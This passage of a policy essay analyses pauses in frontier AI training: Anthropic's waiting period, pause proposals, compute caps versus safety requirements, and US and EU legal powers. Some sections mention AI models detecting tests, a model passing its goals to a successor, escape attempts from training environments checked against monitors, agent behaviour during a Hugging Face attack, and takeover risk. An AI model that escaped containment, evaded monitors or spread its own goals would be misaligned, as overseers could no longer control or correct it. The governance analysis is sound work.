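Tadepalli disputes that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. (METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, which is separate.) Counting the extra research computing cuts AI's share to below half. In that case, limits on research computing would gain more time, and a waiting period less, than the 80 percent estimate implies.

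This objection is reasonable, but it seems to rest on Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal data. It is also partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, AI was still an indirect cause.

All of these delays are forecasts. Lifland described his figures as highly uncertain medians across wide distributions. The forecasters' methods for predicting a Superhuman AI Researcher gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, a spread much larger than most of the delays in the table. The delays may be more reliable than the dates, because an error about how soon AI will automate research affects the forecasts both with and without a pause. But the delay estimates would still be badly wrong if the forecasters had misjudged how much researchers depend on their newest model. Anthropic's trial could help test that dependence, if the company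 measured how fast its teams worked during each 14-day wait and just afterwards.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Critics of pauses argue that computing power and ideas accumulate while training is stopped. When training restarts, a company could use everything that has accumulated at once and produce a much more capable model than its last, with no intermediate models to learn from. One reason Annawang gives for not applying a waiting period to training is that the delay creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used in a large run. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI and later resuming in a worse position "seems like a blunder", and prefers adjusting the speed of development.

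AI Futures Project shares some of this concern. It thinks an international agreement could keep so many chips from being used for AI development that progress would be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Even if companies could use their chips only to serve customers, their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Companies might also prepare training data in advance.

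Lifland estimates that a six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic could make up nearly all of the lost time. This catching up also causes the jump. Even a full catch-up would only put Anthropic where it would have been anyway, so the delay has little effect but isn't harmful in itself. The danger is that Anthropic gets there in one large step. Six weeks of saved-up ideas would probably produce a fairly small step, while several years of ideas and new chips could produce a very large one.

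A pause could also cover more than large training runs. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one in which a company also stops small-scale capabilities research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. Anthropic has done much less than this. Such a pause would answer much of the objection about ideas, because fewer would accumulate, though some alignment research also makes models more capable and chips would continue to improve.

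wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, predicts the opposite of a jump. On this view, recent progress depends on a huge and fragile wave of investment, so a pause would frighten investors and might stop progress for a long time. That would be a loss of control over the restart, much like the one Cruise suffered. It could happen after a long pause across the whole industry, but it seems unlikely after a delay of six weeks at one company that is still selling its existing models. Whether it would be bad is a separate question. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, while people who want a delay of many years might welcome a slow restart.

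### What can overseers finish in two, six or twelve weeks?

Anthropic's safety staff would have had the same six weeks without a delay. The extra work comes mainly from the more than 100 technical staff Anthropic moved to safety. In six weeks, 100 people can do about 12 person-years of work. The delay also gives them a chance to improve security before the next model exists.

Two weeks is enough to investigate one incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI studying how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face attack. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the events. Two weeks can also be enough to fix specific faults, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause in September. But it is a short time to test a new model. Annawang warns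 that more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when one works on a task for a long time.

A company can repair one part of its oversight in six weeks. Anthropic needed about a month in the spring to rebuild its review of training environments. An outside group can examine one part in the same time, as Transluce plans to do with OpenAI's alignment tests. Finishing the repairs and then having outsiders check them would be hard in six weeks. The FAA spent that long just auditing Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, and then gave Boeing another 90 days to write a plan.

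Twelve weeks allows a broader review. METR's assessment of Anthropic took just over 11 weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The reviewers held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. Setting up a new oversight body takes far longer, as the Interior Department found after 2010.

Outside reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A pause that started on 15 July would have ended before then,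 whether it lasted 14 days or 90. METR was working on its larger assessment at the same time, so a review that began on the first day of a pause might be faster.

Preparation would make a short pause more useful. AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government decide in advance who the auditors will be and what they may see, so that they don't spend the pause negotiating access. Auditors would also need to know how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise get around a waiting period by running forbidden research on unmonitored chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

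## What would a frontier AI pause need in order to leave oversight behind?

Choosing auditors in advance is one small part of the proposals for slowing frontier AI. The proposals range from a six-month halt to an international ban that could last decades. They differ most over what would end the halt and who would decide.

### Proposals since 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

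No major company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company in July 2023. Some oversight appeared anyway. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that same month, and the UK announced an AI Safety Institute in November. The letter may have helped by drawing attention to the risks, but neither change needed a pause.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling models that can. This argument is good for research but weaker for oversight, because a regulator that had hired its staff in 2023 would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

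The AI company employees who signed the summer's open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. They did not ask anyone to stop. More than 1,200 had signed by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need for slowing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

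Amodei's September essay was more specific. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

His November essay turned this into an outline for a US law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. The law would also include the waiting period that Anthropic is now trying out. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This seems to go further than his June proposal, which Ryan (2026) summarises in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* as a power to block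 or reverse a model's deployment.

The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland writes that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. In the summer, the project described one simple way to enforce the pause, which is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

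The longest proposed halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods could make even small training runs dangerous.

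| Proposal | What stops | How long | On whose authority | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if they refused | Time |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated | US government, with other countries | Not stated |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Models that pose unacceptable risk, and research use of new models | As long as the risk lasts, or 60 to 90 days for research use | A new US law | Better safeguards, or the end of the wait |
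| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | AI research and development | Until talks succeed or fail | US government, then a deal with China | An international deal, or China's refusal |
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the US and China | Agreement that superintelligence can be built safely |

The employees' statement is the least ambitious of these, but it may describe the right first step, because the other plans all depend on someone being able to check how AI companies use their chips.

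### Safety requirements or a cap on computing power?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they disagree about which kind of limit to rely on. Amodei would stop the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project would limit how much computing power a company can use to make its models more capable.

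Larsen and Dean set out how a cap would work:

1. A company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, what kind of work it was and how many chip-hours it took.
2. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs. Any job that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
3. The company publishes the share of computing power that went to each kind of work, and an independent auditor checks the figures.
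4. Capabilities work must stay below the cap, so the rest goes mainly to customers and safety research.

In their made-up example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities and 4 percent for other research. A 15 percent cap would cut the capabilities share by about three-quarters. They expect such a cap to gain about a year, but think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more lasting system in place.

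The best argument for safety requirements is that they deal with the danger itself. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. A cap would let the company keep using that model on fewer chips, while a safety requirement would make the company withdraw it until the problem was fixed. AI Futures Project, which made this argument in the summer, added that safety requirements reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method. A constant cap causes most of its delay early on, when models are less dangerous and the extra months are worth less.

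The best argument for a cap is that auditors could soon check compliance, whereas nobody knows how to measure the risk of catastrophe reliably. Regulators could compare one company's chip-hours with another's, and a government would find it harder to use the rule against a company it disliked. A safety requirement depends on an assessor's judgment, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars would have strong reasons to pressure the assessor.

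As an example of a possible numerical safety limit, the AI Futures Project suggested a risk of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which would still leave roughly a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover overall. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is one in a billion per flight hour. Converted to an hourly rate, the AI limit for each company is about 14,000 times higher. Aircraft makers can also test parts until they break and study decades of accidents, but there has never been an AI takeover to study.

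In the summer, the group still called a limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system, though it thought the limit would need more preparation. By December, it was arguing against relying on judgments of risk for now. The dispute is therefore partly about timing. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes evaluating risk from restraining capabilities. A safety requirement needs both, but a cap can work while risk evaluation is still poor.

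*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that a company could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe without slowing capabilities research. In its economic model, a company can take computing power for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75 percent, taking it from customers early on cut the chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a long pause would achieve. It also assumes that more computing power reliably produces more knowledge about safety.

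Combining the two rules seems better than using either alone. A cap could apply first, and regulators could raise it for companies that pass specific safety tests, much as the FAA raised Boeing's production limit. On its own, the cap has no restart condition, and counting any job with some benefit to capabilities could discourage useful alignment research.

### Who could order a pause today?

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, including their source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

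But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore threaten a company's European sales but probably couldn't order a pause in training. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly concerned models it had not released.

The US has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which the government reviews frontier models if their developers agree. The government kept the framework confidential, and in September a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

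On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

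The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

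None of these commitments requires a company to stop anything, and the auditors have no deadline. The accord could still help prepare for a pause, because it would put an auditor in each company before anyone needed one. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

No US law clearly gives a federal agency the power to pause AI training. The closest is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used another part of the Act to make companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

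A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that nobody has ever used the Act to slow a technology, and that courts would probably object because Congress wrote it to increase production. The warning is reasonable but slightly too strong, since officials used the allocation power during the Korean War to limit how much steel, copper and aluminum went into civilian goods. But they did so to free metal for weapons, and a president would have to explain how idle chips help national defense.

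The same reader points out that a federal rule usually takes 12 to 24 months to write, and that a single judge could then freeze it. A judge froze the Interior Department's first drilling moratorium in 2010.

State powers are also limited. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state halt training. A court could order safeguards in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, but that would be slow and would bind only OpenAI.

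A new federal law is the most direct solution. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Until a new federal law passes, both a pause in US training and any outside check that companies had paused would depend almost entirely on the companies' consent.

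### Comparing AI with other fields

| | Aviation | Offshore drilling | Laboratories | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted test of safety | Design standards and test flights | Equipment checks and proof of containment | Board reviews and containment levels | None for catastrophic risk |
| Regulator with staff | Yes, though Boeing's employees do much of the work | Yes, though short of expertise in 2010 | Funding agencies and local committees | European Commission for models on sale, no US agency with power to stop training |
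| Visibility | High for flights, low for factory work | High | Low | Low, though large data centers are hard to hide |
| Number of rivals | Two main makers of large airliners | Many companies | Few in 1974, many now | About six US companies, plus Chinese ones |
| What continues | Test flights and some production | Existing wells and shallow-water drilling | Low-risk work and care of enrolled patients | Smaller training runs, AI-assisted research and sales |

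The biggest difference between pausing frontier AI and grounding an aircraft is that AI lacks a comparable test of safety. The FAA could tell Boeing which software to change and then fly the aircraft to see whether the change worked. A regulator can test how an AI model behaves in an experiment, but the model may behave differently elsewhere, and more capable models may detect the test.

The biologists at Asilomar had a similar problem, and matched the strength of containment to the estimated risk. A restart condition for AI could do the same. An overseer could ask whether outsiders had tried and failed to get current models out of the training environment, and whether monitors caught the attempts, instead of asking the company to prove that its next model is harmless. OpenAI ran a rough version of these tests before it resumed training in October. Containment may stop working for models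 much more capable than their overseers, so this condition would apply to the next restart, not permanently.

AI might be easier to observe than laboratory research because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory, sending inspectors to data centers, and banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. That would be very intrusive, but for a pause within the US, company logs and an auditor with access to them might be enough.

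The work that continues during a halt matters more in AI than in the other fields. Test flights helped to end the MAX grounding without bringing a more dangerous aircraft closer. In AI, research that continues during a training delay can bring a more dangerous system closer, so Anthropic's six-week delay should give only a few days of extra time.

### Preparing the overseer before the pause

The earlier cases suggest that the overseer should exist before the work stops. The FAA and the university regulators already had staff and powers, so they could use a halt to demand changes. The Interior Department, by contrast, took about a decade to build a working safety bureau. If an AI regulator began hiring at the start of a six-month pause, it would probably not finish before the pause ended.

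The overseer would also need the power to refuse a restart. Companies could grant something close to this without a new law by agreeing in advance not to resume training until a named assessor confirms that they have met published conditions. A company could break that promise, but it would have to do so openly. METR has the access to make this kind of assessment at Anthropic, but it can only report what it finds.

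Logging should start before the pause too. Otherwise an auditor couldn't compare activity during the pause with normal activity, and could miss work that moved to another team or data center. The rules should cover the use of new models for research as well as large training runs, and the overseer should publish how many exceptions it grants.

Finally, the overseer should have a deadline for answering a company's request to restart. California's DMV had no such deadline in the Cruise case. Some limits should remain after the restart, as they did at Johns Hopkins and Boeing.

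### Would China or less careful companies gain?

Slowing down puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

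Irving proposes a conditional pause, which would limit what a company can lose because the company would resume work if others didn't follow. But Irving concedes that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies are not used to doing. Audited figures on computing power would make that evidence much clearer. A law that applied to every US company would be better still, because none of them would have to move first.

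A US law would not bind China. MIRI's team estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the US stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models and methods and so would slow down too.

Another reply is that US companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a government, so racing ahead could hand China a more powerful model almost immediately. A pause spent on security might increase the US lead. The US can also slow China by restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), who criticizes Anthropic on many other points, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these measures and the existing lead leave room for reasonable precautions.

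The objection is still strong against a pause of several years by the US alone, but much weaker against one of a few months. The US can safely pause alone for less time than a new regulator needs. For a pause to produce oversight, either the regulator has to start work before the pause, or the US needs an agreement with China. MIRI's team admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

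### Should AI companies set their own pace?

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies shouldn't set the pace themselves. Embedded evaluators are modeled on bank examiners, who are in banks only because the government requires it. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's engineers earn may also want a job there, which would make them reluctant to offend the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

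Amodei has since proposed a law that would let the government block his own company's models, so he isn't asking the public to rely on voluntary measures forever. Karpf would probably answer that Amodei's proposals mostly require other companies to do what Anthropic already does.

Karpf is right that voluntary oversight can't replace legal authority, but it can be a useful trial. If evaluators learn now which records they need and how companies resist providing them, Congress can write a better law. The danger is that companies will use the trial to argue that no law is necessary.

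### Could a pause become permanent?

Some people fear that a halt in AI would never end, like the halts to whaling and Cruise's driverless service. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

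Her reply is persuasive for a pause of months. Whaling was a small industry with many opponents, whereas AI companies have enormous wealth and more than a billion users, so there would be constant pressure to restart. In the US, the greater danger is probably that a pause would end too early. The fear is more reasonable for an agreement like MIRI's, which could last for decades and end only when its members accept that superintelligence is safe. They might never agree, though MIRI's team would rather a halt last too long than end too soon.

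### Would a short pause only look like action?

A company can announce a delay, continue most of its research and gain a reputation for caution. Governments can gain the same reputation by signing an accord that has no penalties. Such a pause might even do harm if it persuaded Congress that the problem was under control.

Lifland, who thinks Anthropic's measures fall far short, still sees some value in practising them. A first attempt shows where the definitions are unclear, such as which research counts as safety work during a waiting period. But others benefit only if the company publishes what it learned.

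Anthropic could do more than that in January. Under the accord's timetable, it is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December, shortly before it expects to resume pretraining. The accord doesn't require the auditor to examine the restart, but Anthropic could ask the auditor and METR to do so. It could also publish the conditions for restarting beforehand and wait for their answer before it resumes.
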